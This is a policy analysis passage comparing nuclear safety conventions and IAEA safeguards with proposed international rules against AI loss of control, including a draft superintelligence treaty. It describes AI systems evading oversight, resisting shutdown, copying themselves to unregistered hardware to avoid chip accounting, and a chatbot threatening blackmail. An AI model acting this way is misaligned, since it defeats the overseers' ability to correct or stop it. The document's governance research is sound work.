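# Nuclear Safety Conventions and Nuclear Safeguards as Precedents for Governing Unintended Harm from AI

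## Nuclear safety, nuclear safeguards and loss of control over AI

International nuclear law addresses two different dangers. Safeguards exist to catch states that secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A second set of rules, which governments wrote after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, exists to prevent accidents and limit the damage when one happens. Since 2023, people who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have often named nuclear law as their model, and they have mostly had safeguards in mind. The accident rules have had much less attention, although the loss of human control over an AI system, one of the gravest dangers people see in AI, looks at first sight more like an accident than a treaty violation.

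The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental organisation, has a role in both the nuclear safety conventions and nuclear safeguards. It originated in "Atoms for Peace", a speech that US President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in 1953. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to legitimise a risky technology and draw public attention away from its military side. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, tasks it with promoting peaceful nuclear activities, applying safeguards and developing safety standards, and these three tasks still shape its work.

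### Safety, security and safeguards

The rules on nuclear dangers fall into three fields, according to who or what causes the harm and whether anyone intends it.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear installations and limiting their consequences. Nobody intends these accidents. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) lists the usual causes: earthquakes and floods, failed hardware, fires, burst pipes, a loss of electric power, and human mistakes such as applying a procedure wrongly.

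Nuclear security deals with deliberate harm by people or groups other than the state itself. It covers theft of material, sabotage intended to damage a plant or scatter radioactivity, and other malicious acts. Intent changes the engineering problem because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, studies the defences and plans a way around them.

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA uses accounting and inspections to check that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. A government that diverts material does so deliberately and conceals it. The government under inspection also controls access to the plants and provides the records, so inspectors compare the records with the material itself.

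The fields overlap a little. The steel and concrete around a reactor contain radioactivity after an accident and also keep attackers out, but a barrier that slows an intruder can also slow the crew that has to reach a failing pump. Safety and security both use defence in depth, successive layers of protection arranged so that one failure alone does not cause harm. The IAEA expert group saw fewer such connections between safety and safeguards at power plants. Most of these plants give a government little opportunity to divert nuclear material. The concern lies mainly with facilities that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, so inspectors looking for diversion and engineers worried about a meltdown often focus on different facilities.

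Lawyers usually count liability, the rules on who pays for harm after it has happened, as a fourth part of nuclear law, alongside safety, security and safeguards. The foreword to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) describes a model with these four parts. Liability can apply to both intended and unintended harm.

### How the treaties came about

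The safeguards treaty came first, and the safety treaties followed almost two decades later.

| Date | Event | Field |
|---|---|---|
| October 1956 | States approve the IAEA Statute, which enters into force in July 1957 | Safeguards and safety |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature; it enters into force in 1970 | Safeguards |
| April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union | |
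| 1986 | States adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, in force the same year | Safety |
| 1986 | States adopt the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, in force from 1987 | Safety |
| June 1994 | States adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force from October 1996 | Safety |
| 1997 | States adopt the Joint Convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, in force from 2001 | Safety |

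Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. No comparable treaty covered accidents. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), by the IAEA's advisory groups, recalls that there were no international agreements on nuclear safety when states approved the IAEA's Statute, and that most governments considered safety a national matter. That view lasted until 1986, when radioactive material from Chernobyl drifted over other countries. Two conventions followed later that year. One requires a state to quickly notify other countries that an accident's radioactive release may affect, and the other sets up a system for sending help.

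A convention on preventing accidents took longer. According to the IAEA's overview *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, experts drafted it at meetings between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States and at Chernobyl. It covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. By December 2025 it was binding on 98 contracting parties, made up of 97 states and one regional organisation, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Joint Convention of 1997 applies similar principles and a similar review process to spent fuel and waste.

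The law in each field reflects how that field treats intent. Safeguards rest on inspection because they deal with a government that may be lying. Security deals with criminals, and two of its treaties, the amended convention on the physical protection of nuclear material and the 2005 convention against nuclear terrorism, require states to punish certain acts under their own criminal law. The safety conventions have neither inspectors nor penalties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is an "incentive" convention, which relies on the parties' shared interest in avoiding accidents and on their review of one another. The IAEA's safety standards are voluntary for its member states, as the IAEA advisory groups note, but the agency expects governments to base their national rules on them.

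### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions for severe cases. The system must be capable of undermining control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use its capabilities in that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm.

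The second half of the definition, about regaining control, separates loss of control from ordinary malfunction. AI systems already do things nobody intended. The Report cites an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack him, but the company could still change the system or switch it off.

The Report describes an experiment that shows how unintended behaviour arises without anyone's ill will. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot. Because the coin had never moved during training, the agent had been rewarded just as much for going to that spot as for collecting the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is one route to misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its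 developers, its users or society intend. In a game the result is a missed coin, but the worry about loss of control is that the same kind of error could occur in a system able to resist correction.

Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. Computer Weekly's coverage of the Report lists cyber attacks, manipulation and the effects of AI-generated content as threats under malicious use. In the nuclear field, deliberate harm falls under security.

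Here too, the categories overlap. The Report allows that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional. Some cases of loss of control would therefore start as crimes. A precedent from accident law can cover only the unintended cases, which the Report treats as the more common concern.

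How closely that part resembles an accident depends on whose definition one takes. The Report concentrates on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it. It deals only in part, and elsewhere, with the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer steer. The Singapore Consensus counts both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) complains that most writing on the subject never defines what control is, and argues that people can lose it without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption would do. That last case comes nearest to a reactor accident: machinery fails, the damage spreads, and nothing is working against the repair crew. Active loss of control sits less comfortably in the safety field. A system that hides its actions or resists shutdown has effects like those of the attacker in nuclear security,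 even though no human attacker exists. (The Report defines such capabilities purely by observable behaviour and its effects, and makes no claim that the systems have experiences.)

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. In February 2026 the Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would permit loss of control. That judgement may soon be out of date. By August the Singapore Consensus had reported new research on systems that undermine control and on agents with a high degree of autonomy in cyber operations. It called for continuous monitoring of models with the strongest offensive cyber skills and gave Claude Mythos, from the US company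 Anthropic, as its example.

### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

At least two academic works, from 2019 and 2021, discussed the IAEA as a model for AI before the idea became widely known in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the US Senate. As Röhrlich recounts, he named the creation of the IAEA as a precedent for regulating a technology. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on OpenAI's website the same month, proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

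The phrase "IAEA for AI" could refer to the agency's safety department or to its inspectors. In practice it usually means the inspectors, partly because people who make the comparison often have nuclear weapons in mind, and the inspectors are the part of the agency that deals with weapons. In 2023, for example, hundreds of experts signed a statement that put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war.

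AI also has a tempting counterpart to uranium in the advanced chips needed in great numbers to train the largest systems. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so it seems natural to count and track them as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Critics tend to focus on safeguards too, objecting, among other things, that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. These objections have little bearing on a convention about warning neighbouring countries.

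OpenAI's version would have inspectors enter AI companies to check their compliance with safety standards, which combines the powers of safeguards with the subject matter of safety. States kept IAEA inspection out of all four nuclear safety conventions, so this would go further than nuclear safety law does. Röhrlich's history of the agency suggests why a right of inspection is hard to get: states adopted the instruments for controlling nuclear technology that they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones.

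### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. The final set contained 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

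Hatz sorts these works into four problem areas. Works on the early years of a transformative technology look at the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. They often discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Works on security and strategy borrow the theory of arms races and deterrence; one proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Works on international institutions and agreements mostly discuss the IAEA, along with arms control treaties and the problem of verifying compliance. In the fourth area, domestic safety regulation, researchers study bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for lessons on licensing, audits, liability and incident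 reporting.

Accident prevention appears in the review mainly as a domestic subject. Hatz does not count the works in each area, but only two of those described clearly have nuclear safety between states as their main subject. Cha (2024) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations. Ding (2024) examines when the United States did and did not share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and finds that transferring more complex technology required more trust and technical cooperation. Other works mention the subject briefly, such as the proposals for an AI agency whose functions would include setting safety standards.

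Two out of 43 may somewhat understate the interest, because the search terms Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", but not "nuclear safety" or "Chernobyl". A search built on such words will find work on weapons more readily than work on accidents. Following up reference lists would correct some of this, but only if authors in the field cite work on accidents. The imbalance is large even with a generous allowance for missed papers.

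Hatz's main conclusion is that most works comparing AI with nuclear technology do not need the two to be closely alike. They use nuclear history as a source of concepts, as a warning about what failed, or as a justification for discussing ambitious ideas. This is a fair defence of the literature as a whole against critics, who often dismiss the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology and much of it is intangible. It is a weaker defence of a proposal to copy a particular mechanism, such as peer review or early warning, because these differences affect whether the mechanism would work for AI.

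The case for trying the accident rules is that presumably no government wants an AI system, even its own, to escape everyone's control. Governments therefore share an interest in common standards, prompt warnings and mutual help, and they can pursue these without hunting for each other's hidden facilities. But a government can dread an accident and still conceal one, as the Soviet leadership did in the first days after Chernobyl. It can also fear loss of control and still break a safety rule if complying would mean losing its lead over a rival. So a government can have a motive to cheat without wanting the harm that the rule prevents. The question for each part of nuclear law is whether rules written for accidents fit better than rules written for cheating when no state intends the harm.

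## How safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material

States without nuclear weapons meet their duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Such an agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Its purpose is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely.

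### From declaration to inspection

The process starts when the state declares all the nuclear material covered by its safeguards agreement in an initial report to the IAEA, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also supplies design information for each facility, such as the layout, the route that material takes through the plant and the operator's methods for measuring it. The agency uses this information to mark out material balance areas, zones in which it can measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays. The procedures do not apply to uranium in mines or ore processing, and a state can ask for exemptions for small amounts of material. It can also withdraw material for a military use that its treaties allow, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

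The state then runs a national accounting system with records for every material balance area. It reports changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktake. The IAEA must make full use of this system and avoid duplicating it.

The accounting rules cover accidents only as quantities of missing uranium or plutonium. Accidental loss is one of the recognised changes in stock, and a government must send a special report without delay if an unusual incident leads it to believe that more than an agreed amount of material may be missing. A meltdown that kept all the fuel inside the building need not count as a loss, however much radioactive iodine it released into the surrounding area.

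Seals and cameras spare inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. After counting the contents of a store, an inspector can close it with a seal that shows tampering, and a camera can record whether anyone moves fuel between visits. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting as the fundamental measure and these devices as complements. The agency may attach seals or install its own equipment only if its detailed arrangements with the state provide for it.

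The agency makes ad hoc inspections to check a state's initial report and later changes to it. In routine inspections it compares reports with records and takes its own measurements, but its inspectors may enter only strategic points agreed in advance. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced. The template caps routine inspections at 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. If the agency finds a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, with access to further places. It must first consult the state and get its agreement, but the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can call on the state to take action that the Board considers essential and urgent.

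Inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, so an inspector who noticed a failing pump would have no power under the agreement to order a shutdown.

### How much material, and how soon

To evaluate inspectors' findings, the IAEA needs standards for how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives the significant quantities now in use and estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

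| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

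The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary plants ready, has tested the process and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They help to set the detection time, which the glossary defines as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a bomb, for example the time from diversion to the end of the path. The agency uses the detection time to decide how often to check. Separated plutonium requires more frequent visits than fresh reactor fuel, because a state could turn the plutonium into a weapon within weeks.

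Critics consider the quantities too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb requires 6 kg of plutonium for a builder with low technical capability and 3 kg for one with high capability. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg includes material lost in manufacture, which explains part of the gap. If the critics are right, inspectors who reliably detect a loss of 8 kg could still miss the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon.

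### The material balance

The central calculation is simple bookkeeping:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and finds 112 kg at the closing stocktake. It should have 120 kg, so 8 kg is missing. (In the full version, receipts and shipments stand for all increases and decreases, including plutonium that a reactor produces.)

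Whether a nonzero material balance is alarming depends on the type of plant. Most power reactors hold their fuel in assemblies that inspectors can count one by one, so the balance should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem such as a bookkeeping error. A plant that handles powders and liquids has to weigh, sample and analyse them, and every measurement carries some error, so its balance is almost never exactly zero and can even show a gain.

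The agency therefore has to judge whether a loss of 8 kg is larger than measurement error would explain, which depends on how precise the measurements are. In an illustrative test, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and inspectors accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, so one in twenty balances triggers an investigation when no material has been taken. Inspectors then raise the alarm whenever the measured loss exceeds 1.645σ. If someone has taken 8 kg, the probability of an alarm is Φ(8/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

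With σ at 2 kg, the alarm threshold is 3.3 kg and the test detects the theft about 99% of the time. With σ at 80 kg, the threshold rises to 132 kg and the probability of detection falls to about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. A stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the glossary's example, lowers the detection probabilities to about 95% and 1%.

The glossary puts the expected uncertainty of a material balance at 1% for plutonium reprocessing, so an error of about 80 kg is realistic for a very large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the annual balance at such a plant would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took about 263 kg or more, which is 33 significant quantities.

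The IAEA supplements the annual balance at such a plant with other checks. Its inspectors can verify stocks during the year or observe key operations continuously, and cameras and seals can reveal a removal too small to show up in the balance. Inspectors also have to allow for active deception. The glossary lists ways to conceal a diversion: hiding it within the measurement error, falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The agency can counter borrowing by inspecting both plants at the same time.

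### Looking for undeclared material

These methods apply to material that a government has declared. INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA the right to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use, but in practice the agency concentrated on declared sites. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

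The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state accepts in addition to its safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report on matters that the older rules left out or dropped, including uranium mines, exempted material and some nuclear waste, and it gives inspectors "complementary access" to more locations. Where both agreements are in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It must first have found no sign of diversion, or of undeclared material or activities, anywhere in the country. The IAEA first drew this conclusion in 1999. It describes the conclusion as credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

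Evaluation now covers the state as a whole. Analysts identify every technically plausible route the country could take to obtain material for one bomb, such as diverting used fuel, reprocessing it in secret and turning the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. They then plan checks along these routes, taking into account the country's industry, its record of cooperation and other facts. They do not judge whether the government intends to use any of the routes.

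Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the evidence for this evaluation comes from the state, the agency's own fieldwork and other sources, including information that governments volunteer about one another. An agency database automatically collects news, scientific articles, government documents and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec attributes much of the system's value to comparing these sources. A government can falsify its own reports, but it is harder to make inspectors' samples, trade data and its scientists' publications all fit the same false account.

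### The Board and the Security Council

If the evaluation is unfavorable, the matter goes to the Board of Governors. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that the state has not diverted nuclear material. This burden of proof is low because the Board does not have to find that diversion occurred. The Board must give the government every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. It can then use the measures in the agency's Statute, which include a report to the UN Security Council.

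Iran is the best-known case. Its safeguards agreement had been in force since May 1974. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how the government started a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which Iranian whistleblowers exposed. IAEA inspectors investigated and found a violation, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Negotiations eventually produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which took effect in 2016 and gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its programme and extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which badly weakened the deal, although other parties still supported it when Wasil wrote in November 2024.

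Inspectors established the facts in Iran only after someone else had told them there was something to find. The arrangement that gave them the most access broke down because of a change of government in the United States.

Wasil's other cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons and can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban, but Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked stronger measures there. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

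These cases show that a verification body can establish a violation and still depend on powerful states to act on it. They are weak evidence of how well safeguards work overall, because Wasil chose them to show the limits. A government that considered diverting plutonium and decided against it leaves no case to study, and according to the IAEA's glossary, nobody can really measure deterrence.

### Accounting for chips and computation

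Several proposals would apply nuclear safeguards to AI. Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and she discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of published information about AI models and hardware as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers, for example of incidents or outside audits, as moderately feasible. She gives a low rating to a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. This list corresponds to a nuclear stocktake, which is closer to the core of safeguards than the other two tools.

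Other authors have designed such a body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a similar plan as a treaty, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency to run it. Its drafters present it as an illustration and say its numbers are guesses.

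Both texts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. They ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require oversight of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Parts of the draft treaty follow nuclear safeguards closely, while other parts go well beyond them.

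| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Initial report on all nuclear material covered | Register of all large chip clusters within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days |
| Accounting | Monthly reports of stock changes and regular stocktakes | 14 days' notice of chip transfers; tracking of new chips from the factory; broken chips count until the agency certifies their destruction |
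| Monitoring | Seals, cameras and measurements | Inspectors, cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, devices on the chips, and reruns of declared work |
| Suspected hidden sites | Special inspections and complementary access | Challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours |
| Violation | Report to the Security Council | Calls for sanctions; as a last resort, sabotage or military action by other parties |

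The proposed executive council of 15 states would decide most matters by majority, including challenge inspections. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, so Russia could not block a finding as it blocked action on Syria. But a majority vote cannot make a great power admit inspectors. The treaty provides for force against a determined violator, which would be extremely dangerous if that state had nuclear weapons.

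Chips often carry serial numbers, so an inspector can count them like fuel assemblies and expect none to be missing. Scher and colleagues add that chips are expensive and specialised, and that developers need thousands of them for the most advanced AI systems.

Computation is harder to account for than chips, because a processor can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without changing the inventory. This resembles what the IAEA calls misuse, in which an operator secretly produces plutonium in a declared reactor. The draft therefore provides for readings of power and network traffic, and requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

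Going by the draft's own figures, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities would need roughly two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for training a new model. At half speed, which is closer to normal operation, it would need about four years. Training a forbidden new model this way would be very slow, but the treaty sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, and the same cluster could pass that in about five months at half speed. It could reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in about two weeks. The draft's ban on linking small clusters and its restrictions on research into training across scattered machines are meant to close this gap.

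### What these checks would catch

A chip-accounting system is most likely to catch a government that builds a large secret data centre or runs a forbidden training project in a declared one. The secret site would need a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips from a monitored supply chain. At the declared site, the operator would have to hide the project from several kinds of measurement at once. Detection is not certain in either case. Scher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

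Suppose a government hides nothing. It registers every chip, and a developer trains a system within the limits and with approval. Inspectors find all the serial numbers in place and get the same result when they rerun the declared work. Yet the system has learned a goal that nobody intended, as the coin-collecting agent did, and months later it evades its operators. Every declaration was true, so inspectors find nothing wrong in the accounts. Similarly, Japan had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

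Material accounting also depends on plutonium being missing from a store after someone takes it. An AI model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place. If a system copied itself to outside computers, the chip register would still balance. Monitoring chip use might help by accident, because the runaway system would need processors and its activity on monitored ones might show up as undeclared work, but it could go unnoticed on unregistered hardware.

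The draft treaty contains some measures against honest mistakes. Its agency could demand copies of a model during training, test it, and order a pause if it showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. IAEA inspectors have no comparable power over a reactor. These provisions are a form of safety regulation, and they work only if the agency's staff can recognise a dangerous system when they test one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and that the only acceptable course is to stop such systems from being built until somebody does.

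Safeguards could do most against unintended harm by verifying a ban on large training runs. Such a ban may prevent an accident even if no one understands how the accident would happen, because it would stop the dangerous system from being built. Scher and colleagues give misalignment and AI takeover as their main reasons for a halt, ahead of misuse or rivalry between states. Governments would agree to the limit because they feared an accident, and would want inspectors because they suspected each other of exceeding it.

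How much such a limit prevents depends on where it is set. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same amount of computation each year. Governments would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, or rely on the restrictions on research to hold those methods back. The plan also leaves existing models in use, so the later governments adopted it, the more capable those models would be. The safety of those models, and of any trained within the limits, would depend on how carefully developers built and operated them, which inspectors cannot determine from an inventory of chips.

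## How safety standards assign duties to operators and regulators

Nuclear safety rules cover how carefully people build and run a plant. The operator must show that the plant is safe enough, and a national regulator decides whether it has done so. The IAEA writes standards for both but does not issue licences.

### The three tiers of IAEA standards

The IAEA's safety standards come in three sets. The Safety Fundamentals give the objective and principles of protection, the Safety Requirements set out what people must do to meet them, and the Safety Guides recommend ways to comply. The IAEA says the main users of the standards are regulators and other national authorities. The Safety Fundamentals are a single short document from 2006, *Fundamental Safety Principles*. The first of its ten principles gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever is responsible for the facility. The other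 two sets are much longer. In *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, the British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), counts more than 200 published standards.

Governments take part in drafting the standards. The IAEA explains that five committees of experts and officials, most of them from member states, cover nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies. The agency's Board of Governors approves the Fundamentals and Requirements, and the Director General approves the Guides.

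The IAEA's safety standards are mostly voluntary, so the word "requirements" is a little misleading. The standards do bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. According to the IAEA's *International Safety Standards*, they also bind states that want its technical cooperation.

The standards enter national law by several routes. A regulator can write a standard into its own regulations or check its existing rules against the standard, as ONR did when it reviewed the Safety Assessment Principles that its inspectors use to judge operators' safety cases. Principles can also become treaty law. The duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety rest largely on principles that the IAEA published in 1993, a year before states adopted the Convention. The parties committed themselves to these basic principles rather than to the detailed standards, so experts can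 update the standards without nearly a hundred parliaments having to ratify the changes. After Fukushima, the parties added principles on preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, but put them in the Vienna Declaration of 2015, which the IAEA lists as not legally binding.

### What the Convention asks of states and operators

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) places its duties on governments. Most of Articles 6 to 19 require each party to "take the appropriate steps to ensure" some result. These duties bind operators only through national law. Each government judges for itself which steps are appropriate, although the other parties can question its judgement when they review its national report.

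Articles 7 to 9 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety divide duties among the state, its regulator and the plant's licence holder. Article 7 requires the state to set national safety requirements, ban anyone from operating a plant without a licence, inspect plants and enforce the rules, with the power to suspend, modify or revoke licences. Article 8 requires the state to have a regulator with enough authority, expertise, staff and money, and to keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 9 gives prime responsibility for safety to the licence holder, which runs the plant every day and is the first to know when something breaks. The state must make sure the licence holder meets this responsibility.

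Countries can easily promise to separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, as Article 8 requires, but outsiders have difficulty checking whether they have done so. Japan was a party to the Convention, but until 2012 its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

| Article | What the state must ensure |
|---|---|
| 10 | Organisations involved with nuclear plants give safety due priority |
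| 11 | Money and qualified staff last for the whole life of each plant |
| 12 | Plants allow for the limits of human performance |
| 13 | Quality assurance programmes cover all activities important to safety |
| 14 | Systematic safety assessments take place before construction, before commissioning and throughout the plant's life |
| 15 | Radiation doses stay as low as reasonably achievable and within national limits |
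| 16 | Emergency plans exist on and off the site, with regular tests |
| 17 | Operators and authorities evaluate the site, and neighbouring parties that an accident could affect can obtain information and make their own assessment |
| 18 | The design has several levels of protection and uses technology that experience, testing or analysis supports |
| 19 | Operation follows approved procedures within set limits, and the operator reports significant incidents to the regulator |

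Articles 14 and 19 link these duties into a sequence. The operator analyses how the plant could fail, and the analysis yields operating limits, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum number of working pumps. A commissioning programme must then show that the plant as built matches the design before the operator can receive its initial authorisation. Operating experience feeds back into the assessment, and the limits change if the evidence changes. For new plants, Article 16 also requires emergency plans to be prepared and tested before the reactor goes above a low power level agreed by the regulator.

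Article 6 covers plants that already existed when the Convention took effect for a state. The state "shall" ensure that each plant's safety is reviewed as soon as possible and that, where necessary, the operator urgently makes all reasonably practicable improvements. The weaker "should" applies if the plant cannot reach the necessary level. The state should then carry out plans to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but the timing may depend on energy needs, alternatives, and social, environmental and economic effects. This gives a government that needs the electricity a lot of room to delay. Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until December 2000, five years after Ukraine had agreed with the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the plant.

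### Defence in depth and shared causes of failure

Article 18 requires several levels of protection but does not list them. The usual list of five levels dates from 1996 and comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a group of experts that advises the IAEA.

| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction |
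| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Control systems, routine monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling, automatic shutdown |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit the damage | Protecting the containment building after fuel melts |
| 5 | Reduce harm from a radioactive release | Evacuation, iodine tablets |

The same group set numerical targets. Severe damage to the reactor core should occur less often than about once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and no more often than about once in 100,000 years at a new one. Managing a severe accident well should make a large release at least ten times rarer than core damage. These targets are advisory and do not appear in the Convention.

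Severe core damage has so far been more frequent than the target for existing plants. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Five events are too few for a precise rate, and three of them happened at Fukushima within a few days.

Engineers estimate such frequencies by working out which combinations of failures lead to core damage and how often each failure occurs. The answer depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that three barriers protect a reactor core and that each fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when the barrier has to work. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

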